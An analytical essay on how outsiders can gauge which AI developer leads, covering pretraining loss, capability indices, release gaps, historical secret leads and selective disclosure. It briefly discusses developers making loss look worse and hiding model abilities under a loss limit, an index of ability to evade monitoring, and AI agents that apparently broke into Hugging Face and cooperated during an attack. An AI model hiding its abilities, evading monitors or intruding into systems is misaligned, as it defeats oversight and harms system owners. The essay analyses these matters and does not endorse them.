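The flat stretch in loss before 2026 is a problem for anyone who relies on chip counts. Mowshowitz sees little difference in loss between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, from December 2025, yet OpenAI's electrical power for computing grew more than ninefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. An analyst who used that growth to predict the loss of OpenAI's models would have been badly wrong. Using loss to predict capability would have worked no better, because GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4 on the ECI.

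### A stall, then catching up

Cotra and colleagues' title describes an acceleration, but gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a page of comments on LessWrong, that OpenAI may only have been making up for lost time. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, codenamed Spud, as the result of two years of research coming together. According to gw, it was common knowledge that the company had failed to scale up pretraining over the previous two years. Once it solved the problem, it could apply all that research at once and use chips that had accumulated in the meantime.

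The dates leave time for another, larger training run between Spud and GPT-6.2. gw counts five or six months between the two, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four. gw doesn't claim that this definitely happened, but considers it the leading explanation.

The size of the fall is also compatible with a stall. On METR's fitted lines, loss fell by about 0.07 from late 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.12 over the next nine months. The combined fall averages just under 0.05 a year over the full four years. OpenAI's research could have progressed at that pace throughout, with the benefits appearing late.

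Anthropic's loss curve, which the company published on December 4, offers a partial check on gw's explanation that OpenAI was catching up. Techkoll reports that METR thinks Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was fairly flat. gw is therefore probably right about some of the bend in OpenAI's curve, but catching up is a less convincing explanation for all of it if a company that hadn't fallen behind sped up too.

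### Equal loss, unequal capability

Anthropic's curve came with a reply to Pachocki. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. The table gives examples from *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary of the reply.

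| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index (AECI) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four and the second-lowest score. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, loss fell by 0.028 and the score rose by 10 points. At that rate, the 0.002 drop from GPT-4o to o3 should have added less than one point, but o3 scored 22 points higher. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, as Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Anthropic's models show a smaller effect. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

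Outsiders can compare only the slopes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's published loss curves, so they can't use the curves to tell which company is ahead. Each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be more repetitive and easier to predict than the other.

A shared test would solve that problem, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could build one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). It would show who leads in pretraining and by how much, but converting that lead into months would depend heavily on the rate of progress used. A lead of 0.01 would equal more than five months at OpenAI's old rate and less than one month at its new rate.

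OpenAI's loss trend bends sharply in early 2026, but neither the ECI nor METR's equivalent, the MCI, bends at that point. Techkoll describes a METR research note of December 5 in which Kinniment, Shetty and Goodrich suggest a possible reason, which is that models also differ in how well they use a long output, for instance to work through a problem before answering. Both indices allow long outputs, so a company could raise its scores for a year or two by improving that skill, then raise them further with better pretraining, and the index might climb steadily throughout. This explanation is a hypothesis, and METR has reviewed the note less thoroughly than its full reports.

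One of the four measures that Epoch AI examined gives the idea some support. Progress on WeirdML V2, a test of machine-learning programming, did not speed up when reasoning models arrived, while progress on the other three did. The test allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI explains the result slightly differently, suggesting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

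### Whether developers could manipulate loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits, based partly on loss, that they won't cross until they are better at understanding and monitoring their models. Such a limit would give companies a reason to make their loss look worse than it is. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a very capable model works well without ever using the letter Z. If it gives Z a probability of zero, its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite, because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite.

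Anyone would spot that trick, but a subtler version might go unnoticed. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities that its developer had hidden. Even an honest developer might have good technical reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to change how it splits up text, and either choice would make the model's loss hard to compare.

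According to oaoage, Kaplan also worries that a limit on loss could push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. In that case, the most important increase in capability might not affect loss. They still support the limit as one part of a slowdown. Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and he offers to share data with OpenAI and others.

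Even if nobody sets a limit, a company could discover better training methods and not use them yet, which Larsen and colleagues call an overhang. Its published loss would stay the same while the model it could build next became much stronger.

### Public models are getting harder to measure

Testing whether compute or loss predicts capability requires a good measure of capability, which is becoming difficult to get even for public models. METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a person. It had been doubling about every four months, but then METR's tasks became too easy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR as finding that Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours, which was near the limit of what METR could measure without new tasks. Two models that complete every task in a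 test get the same score, even if one is much more capable.

METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Long tasks are expensive because people have to do them too. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 100 week-long tasks, it would need 12,000 hours of skilled work, or about six years for one person.

Open-ended work raises another problem because no program can check whether the answer is right. In one task, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A developer could be far ahead on tasks with clear answers and only slightly ahead on tasks like these, and a single score would not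 show the difference.

The time horizon is also less precise than it looks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take people half an hour. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

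ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At one doubling every four months, that is almost five months of progress. Such an error would affect every model, so it should distort comparisons between developers less than estimates of how far the frontier has advanced.

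### When a difference in compute is large enough to matter

Compute is most informative about capability when one developer has far more of it than another. At the rate of improvement in methods that Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer with 1% of a rival's compute would need methods about four and a half years ahead to match that rival. If methods now improve tenfold a year, they would still need to be two years ahead. Such a developer is unlikely to have the best model unless it has copied or stolen one.

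OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, the widest gap among the five leading developers. At the older rate of progress, a year's lead in methods would cancel that gap, and a different split of compute between research and serving customers might too. The efficiency gap between Meta and DeepSeek in 2024 was roughly sevenfold, larger than any compute gap among the five. Compute estimates can therefore help outsiders decide which companies could plausibly be at the frontier, but they can't show which of those companies is ahead or by how many months.

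## Second dispute: how long can a hidden lead last?

Counting chips can't show which developer is ahead, but outsiders may not need to know immediately. If strong models always reached the public within four months, outsiders could wait, test them and find out which developer had been ahead four months earlier. An economist studying how well spending predicts capability would lose little by waiting, but a government that wants to stop a company from using a dangerous model has to know while the company is still using it.

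On November 5, METR published its finding that the models Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier, had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold. The finding was still useful for judging how carefully Anthropic had applied its own policy, but it came too late to affect how the company used those models over the summer.

### Release, exposure and rediscovery

A secret lead can come out without ending, and it can end without coming out.

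| What happens | Do outsiders learn of the lead? | Does the lead end? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer releases the model | Yes, though perhaps not how long it lasted | Not at once, but rivals can now study the model |
| A leaker, defector or spy exposes it | Yes, unless a thief keeps quiet | Only if rivals also learn how to copy it |
| A rival independently makes the same discovery | Often not | Yes |

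Rediscovery is the most misleading of these for anyone measuring the frontier. If one company has secretly had a model for a year and another then releases an equally capable one, the public will probably think the second company is ahead.

### Secrets that lasted for years

The British signals intelligence agency GCHQ had a hidden lead in public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first sharing a secret key. GCHQ's James Ellis showed in 1970 that this was possible, and his colleagues Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson found practical methods in 1973 and 1974. The American academics Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the idea in 1976, with a method like Williamson's, and three researchers at MIT found the same method as Cocks in 1977. GCHQ's lead had lasted about six years for the basic idea and two to four for the methods. But GCHQ didn't disclose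 its earlier work until December 1997, so for 21 years the public thought the academics had been first.

An AI lead would probably be shorter. GCHQ's discovery took a few mathematicians and no special equipment, and hardly anyone outside the agency was looking for it. By contrast, several rich companies are now trying to build the same kind of AI by similar methods.

Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for longer, even though a published cipher contained a clue to it. The technique breaks ciphers by tracking how small changes in a message affect the encrypted version. IBM and the US National Security Agency knew of it by 1974, when IBM was designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the technique around 1990 and found the standard surprisingly resistant to it. In 1994, IBM's Don Coppersmith confirmed that IBM had strengthened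 the cipher against it. Anyone could study the cipher, but for about 15 years no outsider publicly worked out what its designers knew. Customers can likewise use a public AI model for years without learning how its developer trained it. But AI researchers often change employers and take what they know with them, which IBM's cryptographers had less opportunity to do.

The Soviet bioweapons programme shows that even a very large organisation can keep a secret. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. The West learned the programme's true scale largely from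 defectors, starting in 1989 with Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes.

An AI accident could mislead outsiders in the same way, by revealing that a dangerous model exists without revealing how capable it is. But an AI company can dismiss or sue staff who talk, which is a much weaker threat than the Soviet state's power to imprison people and stop them from leaving the country.

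Outsiders can also believe in a lead that doesn't exist. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets were far ahead in long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned on this "missile gap" in 1960. Early that year, American intelligence expected 140 to 200 Soviet intercontinental missiles to be on launchers by mid-1961. In September 1961, analysts working from satellite photographs cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, and the real number was probably four.

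The analysts had relied heavily on what Soviet factories could build. Anyone who treats a developer's chip count as a measure of its best model makes a similar mistake, and satellites can't correct it because they can't count models. The analysts' error also affected policy, since Kennedy had already asked Congress to speed up American missile programmes by the time of the new estimate. An AI company that overestimates a rival's hidden model has the same reason to hurry.

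These cases can't show how long a typical secret lasts, because secrets that never came out are missing from the record.

### How long AI models have stayed inside

AI developers have so far kept their models to themselves for months, not years. The table gives the cases with the best dates.

| Model | Earliest known date inside the company | Official announcement | General release | Gap before release |
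|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, full version | February 2019 | February 14, 2019 | November 5, 2019 | Almost nine months |
| GPT-4 | August 2022, when training ended | March 14, 2023 | March 14, 2023 | About seven months |
| OpenAI's mathematics-olympiad model | July 2025 | July 19, 2025 | Unclear | "Several months", by OpenAI's plan |
| Claude Mythos Preview | February 24, 2026 | April 7, 2026 | June 9, 2026, as the related Fable 5 | Three and a half months |
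| Anthropic's "research version" of Claude | By August 10, 2026 | August 10, 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |

OpenAI released a small version of GPT-2 at once but delayed the full model because it feared misuse. Two graduates of Brown University published their own replication of the full model in August 2019, ten weeks before OpenAI released the original. The model was easy to replicate because OpenAI had described the method and training was cheap by today's standards.

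GPT-4 was much harder to match. Microsoft built it into its Bing search engine in February 2023, so people used it for five weeks before they knew what it was. By Epoch AI's scores, no other company's public model equalled it until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus on February 29, 2024. That was about 18 months after OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, but outsiders had known how strong it was since its release almost a year earlier.

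A rival matched OpenAI's olympiad model at almost the same time. OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Google DeepMind announced the same score two days later. About four months later, in November, DeepSeek released a publicly downloadable model with gold-level results. Google DeepMind had already caught up when OpenAI made its announcement, though an outsider who had heard only that announcement might have inferred a long lead.

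Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, calls Mythos Preview the first model since GPT-2 that a company initially withheld from all public use. That claim can only hold for models that companies announced. The software blogger alexcloudstar (2026), in a post also titled *Claude Mythos*, reports that an accidental data leak exposed the model nine days before Anthropic confirmed it, and that only 12 approved partners had access at first. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the partners were to find and fix security flaws in their own software before the model, "or another one like it", became widely available, so Anthropic was evidently planning for rivals to catch up.

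The newest cases are harder to date. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported a result by an unreleased research version of Claude related to the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are spread. Claude raised the proportion of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Three weeks later Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which it described as better at new mathematics, but it didn't say whether this was the same model as the research version.

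On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had found a proof of the whole Riemann hypothesis with Claude. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* that the proof was more than 250,000 pages long. Alpöge called the timing "horrible" but said he "could not live" if he waited longer, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Researcher Claims to Solve Riemann Problem With Claude* (2026), so he had probably held the result back for a while. Outsiders don't know when Anthropic first had a model that could produce such a proof.

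Where internal scores are available, the gap looks small. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) estimates from METR's chart of Anthropic's scores that two unreleased models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points above public models of the same date. At the recent rate of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. dprkay infers from the shared dates that each pair came from the same pretrained model. If so, the comparison measures only how much capability Anthropic held back from models it had released in some form, not the lead of any models it had not released at all.

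All these measurements are biased towards short gaps, because outsiders can measure a gap only after it has ended. Suppose a company releases three models after three, four and five months, and keeps a fourth for three years. For most of those three years, the known gaps will average four months, while the true average is 12 months. Anthropic said in August that it did not plan to release Model 2, and Mills reports a debate at both leading companies about keeping all future frontier models in-house. If they did so, past release gaps would be a poor guide, and outsiders would have to rely on exposure or rediscovery.

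### How quickly rivals catch up

Epoch AI's scores also show how long a public record stands before another company beats it. Twelve models set a new overall record between September 2024 and April 2026. Rivals' public models took between 16 days and seven months to pass them, with a median of about three and a half months. The record set by OpenAI's o3 lasted longest, though xAI's Grok 4 came within 0.2 points of it after 12 weeks, a gap well inside the margin of error.

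Open-weight models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI found that their lag averaged four months from January to May 2026, up from three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Both averages come from a lenient test, which counts an open model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer clearly better. If the open model has to score higher, the 2026 lag is six months. The average difference of 8 points also suggests a lag longer than four months, because at 14 points a year, the frontier took almost seven months to rise that far.

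Open models are further behind on tests that their developers couldn't have practised on. *How far behind are open models* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of eight to ten months when the questions are private and four to six when they are public. For skill at cyberattacks and defence, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at six to seven months as of October 2026. To estimate when a hidden model's abilities will be available to everyone, a government should add the release gap to the open-weight lag. With a release gap of three and a half months and a lag of six, it would have nine and a half months from the day the leader first used the model.

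Rivals might take longer to match a hidden model than a public one, because they can question a public model, train their own on its answers and see which abilities are possible. With a hidden model, they have to rely on their own research, rumours and people they hire from its developer. These figures are therefore better evidence of how long a lead lasts after release than of how long it could last in secret.

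### What a four-month gap hides

As Patel argued, the same delay hides more capability when progress is faster. The table shows the hidden difference, in points, at two rates of progress.

| Gap | At 15 points a year | At 29 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 5 | 9.7 |
| 7 months, as with GPT-4 | 8.8 | 16.9 |
| 12 months | 15 | 29 |

The lower rate is close to the pace before the recent acceleration, and the higher is dprkay's figure for Anthropic's recent trend. Epoch AI says 8 points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. A four-month gap hid less than that difference at the old rate and hides slightly more at Anthropic's new rate, although Anthropic's index and Epoch AI's are not exactly the same.

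### When a short lead could decide who wins

A lead of four months would matter much more if the hidden model helped its developer build the next one. Suppose the leader's score rises from 150 to 155 in four months, then to 165 and then to 185, because each model speeds up work on its successor. The table compares two followers that both reach 150 four months after the leader.

| Months since the leader was at 150 | Leader | Follower that speeds up in the same way | Follower that stays at 15 points a year |
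|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 155 | 150 | 150 |
| 8 | 165 | 155 | 155 |
| 12 | 185 | 165 | 160 |

The follower that speeds up stays four months behind the leader, although the gap in scores grows from 5 points to 20. At the end of the year, the follower that does not speed up would need another 20 months to reach the score the leader has by then. So AI-driven acceleration does not by itself lengthen a lead. The lead lengthens if the follower's models give it less help, or if the leader gains something else from being ahead, such as more money and chips.

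Leading companies may progress in parallel because they all use AI for research, and each should get a similar boost when its models reach a similar level. The median time to beat a public record, three and a half months, fits this. The benefits of a new model may also arrive too late to extend a short lead. dprkay guesses that better pretraining methods take three to six months to show up in finished models, by which time a rival may have caught up. Anthropic found that Opus 4.7, released seven weeks after the company began using Mythos Preview internally, was still roughly on its old trend.

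The boost may differ between developers, however. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI speeds up engineering more at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and substantially more at OpenAI than at Google DeepMind. Such a difference could gradually turn a short lead into a long one, although faster engineering does not speed up research by the same amount. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year.

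Even a constant lead could be decisive if the most important period is short. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. If getting from the first milestone to the second took a year, a follower four months behind would still have its own automated researchers for most of that time. If it took three months, the leader would reach the second milestone before the follower reached the first. The leader could then use its systems to buy up chips, sabotage its rivals or persuade a government to restrict them, and the follower might never reach the second milestone.

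Lifland and colleagues also think China could probably steal the training recipe for such a system, and perhaps its weights. Theft could cut a hidden lead to almost nothing, but the public still wouldn't know about the model or the copy.

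## Third dispute: what can be inferred from silence and from chosen demonstrations?

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, found that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared from some recent foreign scientific journals. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* says he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons. He wrote to his former supervisor, Igor Kurchatov, enclosing calculations and a sketch of a bomb. When Kurchatov didn't reply, Flyorov wrote to Stalin, though it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw the letter, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov*.

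Flyorov found the silence significant because he knew how much physicists had been publishing. The American physicist Louis Turner had counted nearly 100 papers on fission in the year after its discovery. Scientific Russia notes that the people who wrote them had also stopped publishing. Some had probably gone to work on radar, but that would hardly explain why nobody was writing about fission.

Flyorov could not tell from the journals how far the Americans had got. They did not achieve a chain reaction until December 1942, months after his letters. His influence is also easy to exaggerate. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb geographies*, Soviet spies had reported the British and American effort soon after the German invasion of June 1941.

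When an AI developer stays quiet, some observers assume it has nothing to show, and others assume it is hiding something remarkable.

### Less to read than before

AI developers in general have become more secretive, so outsiders can't infer much from one company's decision to publish less. Stanford researchers and their colleagues score developers on 100 indicators of openness about their main public models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), and companies disclosed least about their training data and compute.

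Part of that fall may come from changes in the index. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* notes that the 2025 edition was the first to change the original criteria. That edition also added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. If ten companies had kept an average of 58 and three newcomers had averaged 20, the overall average would have dropped to about 49 without any company becoming more secretive. The newcomers can't explain why Meta's own score fell from 60 to 31, but the new criteria might explain some of that drop.

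Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies, including Google, OpenAI and Meta, submitted reports on their own models for the 2025 transparency index. The researchers had to prepare reports for the other six, including Anthropic, so a company's failure to submit one was not a sign of a weak model. Asking developers for information does help, as they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators in the 2024 edition.

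The trend seems to have continued. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance vendor, Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had stopped disclosing the parameter counts and training durations of several of their largest systems.

Research papers have become less informative too. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. The frontier has recently risen 14 points a year on the ECI, so a paper delayed that long describes research from when the frontier was about 7 points lower. The same month, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's tests and limits. Gemini 2.5 Pro was one of the strongest models available at the time, so the missing card was not a sign of weakness.

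### When silence should be bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed in 1981 that buyers should be suspicious of a seller who could easily prove a product's quality but doesn't. Suppose the quality of developers' models is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each developer knows its model's quality and can prove it at no cost, and investors pay each developer what they think its model is worth.

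If everyone stayed silent, investors would pay the average, 0.5. Any developer above 0.5 would gain by disclosing. Investors would then realise that the remaining developers were all between 0 and 0.5, and would pay them only 0.25. Developers above 0.25 would now disclose too, which would lower the price for the rest to 0.125. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until everyone except the very worst has disclosed.

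A cost of disclosure stops it early. Suppose that disclosing costs c and that every developer below some quality t stays silent. Investors pay the silent ones t/2 on average, while a developer of quality t would keep t − c if it disclosed. At the threshold the two are equal:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c.

If c is 0.3, every developer with quality below 0.6 stays silent and receives 0.3. A developer at 0.5 could prove its quality, but doing so would leave it with only 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If c is 0.5 or more, no developer discloses.

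Silence is also weaker evidence of a bad result when some developers have no results to show. If disclosure were free but half the developers had not measured their models, those with a result below about 0.41 would hide it, because investors couldn't distinguish them from developers that had never run the test. This matters for internal models, since a company may not run a full set of public benchmarks on a system it doesn't plan to sell.

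### Why the best might stay silent too

Disclosing a model's capabilities probably becomes riskier for an AI developer as the model gets stronger. Publishing an extraordinary score can encourage rivals to keep trying, attract thieves and lead officials to restrict the model.

Suppose developers below 0.8 lose 0.15 by disclosing, while those in the top fifth lose 0.9. The table compares this with a case where every developer loses 0.15.

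| | Cost of 0.15 for everyone | Cost of 0.9 for the top fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Developers that stay silent | Below 0.3 | Below 0.6 and above 0.8 |
| Average quality of silent developers | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Share of silent developers in the top fifth | None | 25% |

The best developers stay silent because the cost of disclosure would cancel almost all of the gain. Investors know this and pay silent developers more, so developers with capability between 0.3 and 0.6 can now stay silent and be mistaken for the best. With no other information, a developer has a 20% chance of being in the top fifth. Silence raises that only to 25%, so it provides almost no information.

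Real developers can also show their results privately to investors, so a strong model can attract funding without any public disclosure. Competition, however, encourages developers to publish. Anthropic published its loss curve 12 days after OpenAI published one, much as the theory of unravelling would predict, although a single exchange could have other causes. If a law forbade all such disclosures, silence would be uninformative because weak and strong developers would both have to stay silent.

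Google DeepMind's silence in 2026 shows how easily outsiders can misread a gap in releases. By August, Google had gone months without releasing a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. That month, the research firm SemiAnalysis declared that the laboratory was no longer at the frontier, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026). On September 30, the testing company Artificial Analysis reported that the new Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on its index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) notes that Google's previous model above the Flash class had scored 30.

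SemiAnalysis may have been right about the models that people could use in August, but it was wrong to infer a gap in research from a gap in releases. GPT-4 was released seven months after it was trained, which suggests that Argon, or something close to it, probably existed by August.

A joint warning can be puzzling for a similar reason. In early December 2026, three US cyber and intelligence offices issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Eight companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also called for a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers. The head of Cloudflare, one of the eight, added that there were worse things than cracking RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz (2026) told readers to upgrade but postponed a full account until the situation was clearer.

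Rivals seldom sign the same urgent statement, so this one suggests that something important had happened. But officials have wanted the upgrade for years, and calling for it would make sense whether someone had broken a cipher or only expected to break one soon. Like Flyorov, outsiders could infer that something was being kept secret, but not what it could do.

### What a proof can prove

The best public evidence of what unreleased models can do is the mathematical results that Anthropic and OpenAI obtained with them in 2026, including the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians can check a proof without trusting the company that produced it, but they can't do the same with a benchmark score for an unreleased model.

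A proof sets a floor on the combined capability of everything that went into it, including the people who guided the model and the computing power they used. If a mathematician spent weeks choosing the approach, the model alone may be less capable than the result suggests.

It is much harder to learn how capable the model usually is. Suppose one company's model solves 1% of a certain class of problems and the company tries it on 500 of them. It will solve five on average, and the chance of at least one success is over 99%. Another company's model solves half of the same class, and the company tries it on ten. It will also solve about five. If both companies publish only their successes, outsiders will see much the same record for two models whose success rates differ fifty-fold. To tell the models apart, outsiders would need to know how many problems each company attempted and how much it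 spent on each.

The International Mathematical Olympiad avoids this problem because the organisers choose the questions and everybody knows there are six. So when OpenAI announced its model's result in 2025, outsiders also knew that it had missed one question.

A proof also doesn't show the limit of what a system can do, because the company may not have tried its hardest problem yet or may prefer not to publish the answer. The company also chooses which subject to demonstrate. Mills's sources described rapid advances in cybersecurity and AI research as well as mathematics, but a company has good reasons to demonstrate the mathematics. Proving a famous theorem impresses recruits and alarms few people, whereas publishing a list of newly broken computer systems would do the opposite. The people most worried about concentration would rather see a demonstration of AI research, but a company is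 least likely to give that one.

For the same reason, outsiders can't rank two developers by their proofs. One may have given its best model to mathematicians for months while the other used its model to improve training code.

### Evidence that nobody chose to show

OpenAI did not arrange its agents' intrusion at Hugging Face as an advertisement, and Hugging Face had its own records of the intrusion and its own reasons to speak about it.

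The intrusion also allowed METR to publish a brief independent investigation of how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together. Without the incident, outsiders might have learned nothing about how those models cooperate during an attack.

Accidents are less carefully chosen than demonstrations, but they are still a biased sample, because somebody has to notice them. Suppose a weak model succeeds in 5% of its attempts to break into a system, and defenders notice 90% of those successes. A stronger model succeeds in 80% of its attempts, but defenders notice only 5% of its successes. If each model makes 100 attempts, defenders will notice, on average, 4.5 break-ins by the weak model and 4 by the strong one. A count of known incidents would make the weak model look slightly more capable.

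How often incidents happen also depends on what a company lets its models do. A developer that gives its agents internet access and few safeguards will have more accidents than a careful developer with a more capable model. A long period without incidents is therefore weak evidence about capability, although it may be a good sign about safety.

### Two statements from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reported "no significant end-to-end acceleration" as its first finding on AI research. On November 29, the Financial Times published an interview with the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu. According to The News International's summary of the interview, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities.

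The contradiction is smaller than it looks. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that "recursive self-improvement" is the newspaper's summary, not a quotation from Kavukcuoglu, and that the interview gives no figure for the effect. Faisal adds that someone checked eight viral claims about the interview against its text and found support for only three.

AI can also help with many parts of research without making the whole much faster. In 2025 Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve sped up a key part of Gemini's software by 23%, which cut total training time by only about 1%. A 23% speed-up cuts a task's time by about 19%, so that part must have accounted for roughly 5% of training time. The October report's figures fit the same pattern. The share of code changes with heavy AI involvement rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes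 needed repeated human guidance or contributions.

"Major factor" and "no significant acceleration" can also both be true if new ideas are getting harder to find, because a laboratory may then need more help from AI every year just to keep progressing at the same rate. Decrypt reported in October that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily, and that the company credited Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. That explanation does not rule out a large role for AI. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, their employer has a strong incentive to buy more compute for their experiments. One executive could then credit the compute and another the AI for the same improvement.

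It is also possible that something changed after September, when the code figures in the safety report end. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18. But these models offer different trade-offs between speed and depth, and a company can make several such versions from much the same research. The launches are therefore better evidence that Google was releasing models quickly than that its research was moving quickly.

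The two statements also had different audiences. A safety report that found a large acceleration might have obliged Google to take precautions or explain why it hadn't. Kavukcuoglu's remark came about a month after investors, worried about spending on AI, had cut Alphabet's market value by about half a trillion dollars in one day. In August, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, had called recursive self-improvement the core investment thesis behind the industry's spending, according to Bao's *谷歌DeepMind高管：AI千亿资本支出是人类史上最大科学赌注*. Sekhon also admitted that AI revenue did not yet support that spending. Such an executive would probably credit AI with recent progress whether its contribution was large or small. If the chance of that were 90% when the contribution was large and 80% when it was small, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.1, and the remark should hardly change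 anyone's estimate of the contribution.

Admissions that don't serve the speaker's interests are more useful. Google had little to gain from showing in a safety report that heavy AI involvement in its code had doubled in five months. Kavukcuoglu had said on a company podcast earlier in November that AI agents controlled only part of the compute used to train the next generation of Gemini, although a larger claim might have pleased investors. Both details suggest that AI was doing a growing share of the work under human direction, which is closer to the October finding than to the headlines about the interview. The October finding also deserves more weight because Google DeepMind gave figures with it, though the company also chose which figures to publish.
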